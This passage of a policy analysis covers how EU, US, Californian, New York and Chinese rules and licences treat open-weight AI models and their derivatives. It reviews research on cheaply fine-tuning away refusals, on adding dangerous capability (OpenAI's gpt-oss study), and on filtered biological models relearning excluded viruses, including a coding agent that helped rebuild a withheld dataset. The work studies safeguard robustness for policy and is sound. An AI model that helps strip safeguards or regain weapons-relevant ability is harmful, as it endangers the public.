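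Enforcement has begun with requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, gets this extra time, but gpt-oss does not because OpenAI published it three days after the cutoff.

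The one-third rule appears to stand as of December 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, lists April and July 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, so the Commission may have reissued its text, but the update reports no change to the rule for modifiers. The 10²⁵ threshold is less settled. Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would soon pass it and that experts and EU governments wanted it updated, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. If the Commission raises the threshold, more open-weight models will have no one responsible for their systemic risk.

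### California and New York

California came closest to holding a model's first developer responsible for other people's derivatives. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the bill text at Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A copy fine-tuned with more operations than that, at a cost above $10 million, would have counted as a new covered model, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

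*Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, explains that the original developer would have stayed responsible for a fine-tuned model unless the fine-tuning exceeded both the computing line and the $10 million line, in which case the fine-tuner would have taken over. At $2 per chip-hour, the 3 × 10²⁵ operations needed to reach the computing line cost about $42 million, so that line would have been harder to cross. If the invented release had been a covered model, its developer would have been responsible for all the derivatives in the table, including the $5 million one.

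The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred developers from making a model or its derivatives available to the public where this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer of open weights would therefore have had to consider versions with the safeguards stripped out before publication. This duty resembles the worst-case claim with a very high *c*, but it required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. The state's Attorney General could have sought a fine if a failure to take such care caused or materially enabled a critical harm.

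An earlier version of the bill, quoted in thezvi's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, set a relative threshold like the EU's. It released the original developer from responsibility once someone fine-tuned the model with more than 25 percent of its original training computation.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The legislature passed a milder law, SB 53, the next year, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on their models, and developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law explicitly covers the kind of harm a weapons ban would address, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level assistance in creating or releasing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear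 weapons, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

SB 53 drops the idea of a covered derivative. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the total includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Someone who fine-tunes another company's very large open model with 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations doesn't become a frontier developer, even though the model's total exceeds the threshold, because the law defines a frontier developer by how much computing power that person has used or intends to use. In practice, the counting rule stops a company from staying under the threshold by splitting its own training into stages.

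SB 53 thus requires the original developer of a stripped model to publish its approach to catastrophic risk, but does not make it responsible for what others do with the weights. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the law also requires the developer to explain how it secures *unreleased* weights, but this requirement no longer applies to a model once the developer has published its weights.

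SB 53 has no special rule for distilled models either, so the law covers them only if their own training passes 10²⁶ operations. In findings reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Many open-weight models belong to one of these groups.

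New York's RAISE Act at first went further on distillation. The version legislators passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this version also had a narrower standard of liability than SB 53, because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. In October, MultiState (2025) described the bill as similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and the distillation clause may not have survived them. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 developers do not yet have to comply.

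### US export controls

Neither state regulates what leaves the country. The federal Commerce Department does, and its export rules cover goods, software and technology, including information needed to develop or produce controlled items. The rules exclude most information and software already made public without restrictions on who may pass it on. An open-weight model fits this exclusion, so an American can send it abroad without a licence, and so can the person in Portugal who passes it on to Brazil.

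Some controls still apply to people when the model file itself is not controlled. Americans may not knowingly support certain foreign nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes without a licence, and helping such a programme use a public model could count as support. This prohibition depends on what the helper knows and does, and it does not require anyone to examine the model.

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control weights directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted all published weights, because the Commerce Department judged that the economic and social benefits of open release outweighed the risks at the time. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since an adversary would have little reason to steal a model weaker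 than one it could download. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

The rule set a separate threshold for derivatives. A model built from published weights stayed exempt if the additional training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10 percent of the total, whichever was higher. The table applies this and the other thresholds to an original model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

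| Rule | Where the line falls | Below the line |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations | The modifier is not a provider |
| SB 1047, earlier draft | 5 × 10²⁵ operations | The first developer is responsible |
| SB 1047, as passed | 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | The first developer is responsible |
| US weights rule, January 2025 | About 2 × 10²⁵ operations | The derivative needs no export licence |

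The lowest of these thresholds is almost five million times the size of the fine-tuning run in the EU example. Officials working on market regulation, catastrophic risk and export control all set their thresholds for people who could afford to train something close to a new model. None of these thresholds would have made the maker of a cheap stripped model take over the first developer's duties.

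The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but a year later it restricted the export of two models by letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter of 12 June 2026, in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its closed Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to public reporting, a US company had warned officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities.

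The department cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited an export regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers both uses novel. The department had not previously treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. Since 2009, it had advised companies that remote use of software, without a transfer of code or technology, was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

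Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. A customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the original directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The shutdown was temporary, and in November 2026 Anthropic released a newer Fable model for general use.

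The letter took effect quickly because Anthropic held the weights. An open-weight developer that received a similar letter after publication would have no way to shut off access. The department might write before publication, but that would test its authority further, and US courts have treated some computer code as protected speech. Whether that protection extends to weights is unsettled. For now, the United States could truthfully tell other states that it has restricted foreign access to a closed model over a security concern, but not that it licenses, or even knows about, the movement of open weights and their derivatives between other countries.

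### Chinese rules on public services

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China. In force since August 2023, they apply to both open and closed models, as the Centre for Future Generations notes, and deal mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. They define a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer a service.

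A Chinese company that fine-tunes someone else's model and offers it to the public as a chatbot is therefore a provider, however little computing power it used. Chinese regulators don't have to decide, as the EU's do, when a modification is large enough to make the modifier a provider. The Measures also require providers to use base models from lawful sources. Under technical guidance from 2024, providers that build on another company's model should choose one registered with the authorities, which gives the state some view of which domestic models are built on which others.

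The Measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so the state cannot use them to monitor what happens outside public services. Someone who removes a Chinese model's safeguards and runs it at home offers no service, and someone who does this in Brazil is outside the Measures altogether. Publishing weights for foreigners to download does not obviously count as a service to the Chinese public either. If China had to make the territory claim, these rules would help it much less with downloadable weights than with chatbots.

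China's national AI Safety Governance Framework deals more directly with weapons. A standards committee published it in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The revised text lists misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks. It also warns that open-source release can spread a base model's flaws to models built on it and can make it easier for criminals to train harmful models. However, the framework is guidance, and it does not specify when responsibility passes from the original developer to someone who modifies the model. China does not appear to have turned its concern about derivatives into a binding duty on open-weight developers.

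### Licences that forbid weapons use

A developer can try to control derivatives by contract. Meta's licences for its Llama models forbid military use and work on weapons, and require anyone who passes on the models or derivatives to include the terms. DeepSeek's licence for the first release of its V3 model, in December 2024, also barred military use. A month later the company published R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that allows almost anything. Using R1 to work on weapons therefore doesn't breach its licence, though it may be illegal.

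A licence can include a weapons clause and still count as open under EU rules. The European Commission allows free and open-source licences to include proportionate, non-discriminatory restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety or security. Meta's Llama licences probably fail the Commission's test for another reason, because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A state could therefore require such clauses in every open release without disqualifying the models from the EU exemption.

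Enforcing licence prohibitions is much harder. The Centre for Future Generations cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, despite explicit prohibitions in the licence. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it is not publicly known to have sued anyone over it. No other developer is known to have sued over weapons use of an open-weight model.

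To sue, a developer would have to discover the use, identify the user and find a court with jurisdiction over them, possibly in the country whose army used the model. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights, and without copyright the developer may have no claim against someone who got the file from a third party and never agreed to the terms.

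## Experiments that fine-tune open models for harmful use

Laws and licences don't physically stop anyone from modifying a model, so a state also needs to know what modification can achieve and how much it costs. Researchers have measured this by modifying models themselves. Some of their experiments remove a model's refusals, so that it gives out information it already contains. Others try to add abilities that the original release lacked. Either change can undermine a state's compliance statement. The state might rely on refusals that someone else removes cheaply, or correctly report that a model contains little relevant information before someone trains it on more.

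### Removing refusals

The first estimates of the money and data needed to undo a model's safety training date from 2023 and 2024. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites one team that did so with Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another that needed only about 100 training examples.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the effect of stripping changes with a model's size. The researchers tested Llama-3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion, before and after stripping them. They measured the share of dangerous requests that each model answered, using 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that they wrote with the help of another language model. They also measured the share of correct answers on a benchmark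 of nearly 4,000 harmless multiple-choice questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. Multiplying the two shares gives their estimate of a model's "effective dangerous capability", and the difference in that estimate before and after stripping is the "safety gap".

Removing refusals greatly raised *a*, the share of dangerous requests a model answered, but barely changed *k*, its accuracy on knowledge questions. On biology, the original Llama models typically answered fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests, while versions with refusals removed answered up to 95 percent. Accuracy ranged from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest, with or without refusals.

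Suppose the smallest and largest models each answered 5 percent of requests before stripping and 95 percent afterwards. The smallest model's score would rise from about 0.03 (0.55 × 0.05) to 0.52, and the largest model's from about 0.04 to 0.81. An inspector who tested only the original releases would see almost no difference between the two models, although the larger one is much more dangerous once someone strips it. The real results followed this pattern, except that a 70-billion-weight Llama model answered dangerous requests far more often than other models in its family even before anyone modified it.

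The absolute numbers are less reliable than the pattern. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing and answers everything would still score about 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that the product will be too high if models do worse on real weapons questions than on harmless substitutes. A direct test would need real questions with expert answers, which would be dangerous to publish. Compliance is also hard to count. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal from West Point, uses the term "hedged compliance" for an answer that opens with a refusal but then supplies everything requested. It also points out that confident but nonsensical answers give no uplift.

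An attacker also needs the stripped model to work. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a paper on why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode, counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps its general capability. One of the two methods that Dombrowski and colleagues tried lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. The other method needed less computing and did almost no damage, so a state can't count on stripping to ruin a model.

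The researchers had one server with eight H100 chips, which they estimate is enough for models of up to about 300 billion weights. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the server rents for $16 an hour. Any budget *c* that states might plausibly write into a worst-case claim would therefore cover stripped models.

OpenAI got the same result with its own model, gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned it until it refused almost no unsafe requests, while keeping its score on a general science benchmark. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20 percent. A state that reported the zero would have described the released model accurately but given a badly misleading picture of what its weights could do after fine-tuning.

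*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models share this weakness whenever their developers sell fine-tuning as a service, and cites an attack that worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. This is a fair point against assuming that models are safe because they are closed. But the provider of a fine-tuning service can detect such an attack and cut off the customer, as Toh and Jain in effect reply.

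### Adding ability: OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

To find out how much somebody could add to what gpt-oss already knew, OpenAI attempted the job itself before releasing the model.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who couldn't build such a model from scratch but had technical experts, good infrastructure, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They then acted as that adversary, using OpenAI's most effective internal tools for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. They started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models in the release.

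For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser, answer specialist questions and find mistakes in laboratory procedures, and removed its refusals. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared the results with o3's, using a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that OpenAI could make was no more capable than o3, it was presumably below "High" as well. The table combines the paper's results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

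| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | 63% (strong individual), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two | About level |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below | Below |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below |
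| Professional hacking puzzles | Not measured | Unknown | 3 points below |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Not measured | Unknown | Neither succeeded unaided |

Fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 are about level on the test of practical know-how. The paper puts gpt-oss one point ahead, while the model card puts o3 ahead, probably because the two documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss. A lead that reverses between versions of one model is too small for a treaty to rely on heavily. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models on this test, open and closed, came within five points of estimated expert performance.

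Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser, rather than to new knowledge. In the safety-gap study's terms, *a* rose a great deal but *k* rose rather less, even with a large budget and expert trainers. The model still fell short of the experts on the test of published procedures, although the researchers had trained it specifically for that test.

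The cybersecurity training achieved even less. The original model had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove, and the trained model's gain on the professional puzzles was within the margin of error. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. That may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts would probably expose an intruder on a live system.

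Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and abandoning promising approaches. Cybersecurity training did little to fix these, but a better base model would start with fewer of them. So the finding that fine-tuning adds little to hacking ability may hold for gpt-oss but not for a later release.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models of the time: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. Fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about 3 to 5 points above the DeepSeek model with a browser. But on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release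 might add slightly to the biological capability that was openly available, without significantly advancing it.

### What the outside reviewers found

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on laboratory procedures and a new test whose procedures cannot be found online.

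METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It considers five of its six urgent recommendations implemented and the sixth only partly addressed. The sixth asked for clear criteria for when a model counts as "High". OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasoning behind them. It described its decisions as a holistic process that weighs test results along with other evidence.

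This gap affects the whole argument, because the study's yardstick is a model that OpenAI had placed below a line nobody outside could see. METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was the test of published laboratory procedures, which made that single test unusually important. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop it from its thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap. (o3 also fell short of the experts on the new test of unpublished procedures, so the classification had some further support.)

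The reviewers worked under several constraints. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could implement within 14 business days, and the transcripts METR first received came from a fine-tuned version of a different model, o4-mini. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It removed a reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but says it did not change its conclusions. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and the reviewers did not repeat the fine-tuning. In a later account of its external testing, OpenAI says it asked for a review of its methods because the fine-tuning took so many resources.

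### How far the result supports a worst-case claim

Despite these limits, the study comes closer than most published work to the evidence a state would need for the worst-case claim. It examines what others could make from a release, states roughly what they could spend, and compares the result with a danger level. A worst-case claim that holds for a seven-figure budget also holds for every smaller one, because anyone with that budget could choose to spend only $500.

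The study cannot prove that claim, because OpenAI made only a few of the possible derivatives. It also measured test scores, mostly on harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, rather than how much the model helped real people.

How far the result applies to other derivatives depends on how good the attempt was. OpenAI's training tools were almost certainly better than those of any criminal group, which makes the study cautious in one respect. But Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data was fairly small, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and that their model worked with basic tools. They also did not try putting back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, whereas Tse and colleagues want worst-case analysis to cover the full range of what people do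 to open weights, including merging and distillation.

New methods also appear after the test. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), published about five months later, describes improving open-weight models by fine-tuning them on harmless-looking answers from a closed model.

OpenAI's scenario of a single adversary also excluded some plausible actors. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up would mean no harm, but it would have specialist data and perhaps a larger budget than the adversary. For a ban on weapons assistance, it may be a more realistic source of a dangerous derivative than a criminal with a million dollars' worth of computing.

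The comparison with other open models has a different weakness, because its result can change when new models come out. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the study, and OpenAI's follow-up tests showed that both were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. This made the case that the release added little much stronger, although gpt-oss itself was no safer than before.

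OpenAI compared its fine-tuned version of gpt-oss with rival models that it had not fine-tuned, and in most tests those rivals had no browser. The comparison therefore understates what people could already have made from the other models and probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added. Because this bias runs against OpenAI's conclusion, it makes that conclusion more credible as a statement about August 2025.

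The comparison is much less useful as a standing rule. A developer repeating it now would measure its model against newer open releases such as Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Small increases can compound from one release to the next, so Wallace and colleagues say developers should also consider absolute risk.

Few developers appear to have published anything comparable. Dombrowski and colleagues examined public reports in 2025 and found no sign that Meta or Alibaba had removed their models' safeguards before testing them, and no safety evaluations from DeepSeek. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before any open release.

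Cost is one likely reason. An outside laboratory can measure the effect of removing refusals with one rented server and a public toolkit. Adding as much ability as possible takes a large budget, specialist data and training tools that only a few companies have. The effect of removing refusals is therefore easier to check independently, but it is also the less uncertain of the two.

### What a foreign government could take from such a study

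If the United States had sent China the gpt-oss study with a compliance statement, Chinese laboratories could have checked the findings about refusals themselves by removing the published model's refusals and repeating the tests. They could also have tried to train the model to be more capable.

Officials could not check OpenAI's own attempt, because the company did not release the fine-tuned weights, for good reason, and some of its training data and tests are private. The outside review would help only a little, since a rival government is unlikely to have much trust in reviewers who needed the company's permission to publish. Officials also could not tell how close the model came to "High" without knowing OpenAI's threshold for it. METR suggests that developers publish fixed thresholds, or at least share them with reviewers before testing begins. Under a ban, the states would have to agree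 on thresholds anyway.

The study also leaves out much of what a ban would cover. The published test results cover biology and cybersecurity but not nuclear or chemical weapons, even though OpenAI's "High" category includes chemical risks. The United States could accurately say that in mid-2025 one expert team with a seven-figure budget did not make gpt-oss clearly more capable than o3 on a named set of tests. It would need other evidence about nuclear and chemical weapons.

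A stronger version would let a foreign or joint team do its own fine-tuning before publication, when a bad result could still stop the release. An open-weight developer would lose little by sharing early, since it plans to give everyone the same file within weeks. But if the team found the model too dangerous to publish, the foreign government would already have a copy. To prevent this, the team would probably have to work on machines that the developer's side controls, where it could train and test the model but not copy it.

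## Experiments with safeguards meant to survive modification

Anyone who can rent a server can remove a model's refusals, and the model keeps the knowledge they guarded. For a state's assurance to stay true after download, the safeguard would have to survive modification. Researchers have tried to build such safeguards either by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, or by training the model so that later tampering takes more work.

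### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The safety-gap study uses *a* for the share of dangerous requests a model answers and *k* for the model's knowledge. Stripping out refusals raises *a*, but filtering the training data keeps *k* low. Someone who strips a filtered model gets one that answers dangerous requests but knows little about the subject. To go further, that person must find the missing material and train the model on it, so the protection from filtering might outlast refusals.

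*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test. The researchers, working mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

The filter started from a list of terms drawn from papers on hazardous biology. The stricter version removed every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8 percent of the main training data and 9 percent of a smaller, more specialised set used last in training. The other version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents in that last set and keep the harmless ones, so it removed only 5 percent of the set. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

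The researchers tested the models' knowledge with harmless stand-in questions, as in the safety-gap study. The standard multiple-choice version is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent right. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the options never appear side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the added version. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

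Then the researchers attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens. The filtered models showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as models with defences added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning, such as further training on Wikipedia text, did not restore the missing knowledge to the filtered models, but it quickly broke the added defences. Many modifiers resemble the Portuguese hospital, and a state could therefore say in a compliance statement, with some confidence, that they won't restore the knowledge by accident.

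Filtered models can still get the missing knowledge from the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues built 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. The researchers point out that a person who has the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little in that case. A model that can search thousands of papers might add more. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model without knowledge of a subject is worse at searching the literature on it than a model with that knowledge.

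The attack also cost little, even though it took 10,000 steps. By the rule of thumb used earlier, fine-tuning 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸), or about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is roughly nine hours on one high-end chip, or $18 at $2 an hour. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume higher prices and put the cost of reversing the safeguard below $100 if the attacker already has suitable text. Both figures are well under the smallest of the three budgets in the earlier example.

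These models were small and weak for their size, so the result may not carry over to a frontier release. There is some evidence that filtering works better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents filtered, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

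The factor of 7,000 measures how much medical learning the filter prevented during the original training, not the effort needed to undo the filter, which was far lower. The token filter withstood about ten times as much fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training. Rathi and Radford also found that developers can still teach a filtered model to refuse questions on the missing subject, so they can use both safeguards.

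### Training a model to resist tampering

The second approach is to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover from a model that may have learned it. In some methods, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model on harmful material during training, then adjusts the weights to make the same attack less effective. Another method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics. If such training works, small changes to the weights no longer restore the dangerous ability. An attacker would have to make large changes, which cost more and may damage the rest of the model.

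These safeguards have performed poorly so far. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when outsiders attack them, even the best withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Defences that last longer tend to harm the model's general knowledge and fluency. One likely reason for the gap between inventors' and outsiders' results is that each team trains its defence against a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can pick a different one.

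Until recently, nobody could compare the defences properly, because each team chose its own attacks, data and scores. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of one Llama model with published defences. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test. Under the most damaging of these attacks, every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74.

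Hossain and colleagues tested defences meant to keep a model refusing, not models that lack the dangerous knowledge in the first place, so their result does not weaken the case for filtering training data. Filtering's main weakness is that a model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that adding circuit breaking prevented this. But when they fine-tuned a model and also gave it the information, all of their defences failed.

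In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved the tamper-resistant training into the original training run. They filtered out medical documents and, once every 50 steps, trained the model to get worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. An attacker had to train a model with about 1 billion weights on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The attacker needed 0.10 million tokens against filtering alone and 0.15 million against a standard method applied after training. Compared with filtering alone, DETER raised the number of tokens needed threefold for their smallest model and twentyfold for their largest.

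A twentyfold gain is impressive, and it seems to grow with model size, although the researchers used slightly different settings for the largest model. But the gain is tiny in absolute terms, since at the chip speed assumed earlier, 2.09 million tokens take about half a minute on one chip and cost two cents. Glarou and Jaggi also stress how small these budgets are.

### Biological models that relearned what developers left out

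Some AI models read DNA or proteins instead of text. They are usually much smaller than the leading language models, and their developers typically publish the weights. Evo 2, trained on genomes from across the tree of life, predicts the next letter in a DNA sequence. Its developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so that the public release would not help anyone design a human pathogen.

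In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests called BioRiskEval to check how well this exclusion held. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on some of the missing viruses and checked its predictions for a species they had held back. When the viruses used for fine-tuning belonged to the same genus as that species, 50 steps were enough for the model to predict it as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training. That took 0.72 hours on one chip. When they held back a whole genus, fine-tuning helped much less. In one virus family, 1,000 steps reduced the model's uncertainty by about 20 percent, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

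Wei and colleagues also asked Evo 2 to rank mutations by their effect on a virus. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, which took 28.9 chip-hours, the correlation between its rankings and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a model trained without such filtering. But they got almost the same correlation, 0.159, without any fine-tuning by fitting a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activity. The filter had apparently suppressed the ability in the model's output without keeping it out of the weights. This is a problem for a state relying on the filter, because an ordinary test of the released model would have shown almost none of this ability.

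None of this makes Evo 2 a practical tool for making weapons. In their plain-language account, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call correlations of around 0.2 far too low for reliable misuse.

A companion study supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans. On 12 genomes excluded from the fine-tuning, this model did slightly better than a control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria, but the difference was not statistically significant. They then tested whether the model could identify which mutations help an unfamiliar virus escape immunity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.59, compared with 0.8 for an existing tool built for that task.

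Neither study could measure how much ability the filter had removed, because no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training matched pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in the larger models, and left their performance on other proteins largely intact. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. At 3 billion weights, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 chip-hours, or $47 to $79 at $4 per chip-hour.

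All these attackers were specialists, and lack of skill may stop more people than lack of money. In March 2026, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black tested the skill barrier in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the research organisation GovAI. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, tried to repeat Black's Evo 2 experiment with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, while Black, an expert, had needed several weeks. Black's team had withheld its dataset, but the agent never refused to help and assembled a similar one from public sources.

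This is at best suggestive evidence about novices. The study had no control group and only one participant, who already knew how to train AI models. The agent could also use code that other researchers had published since Black's study. The improvement on held-back viruses was again not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge these limits and think the fine-tuned Evo 2 poses little risk, since better public models exist. Even so, the agent did most of the difficult work, and agents have improved since March. The case also complicates the first developer's compliance statement for closed models, because a closed model helped to undo the safeguard on an open one.

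### Why the results differ

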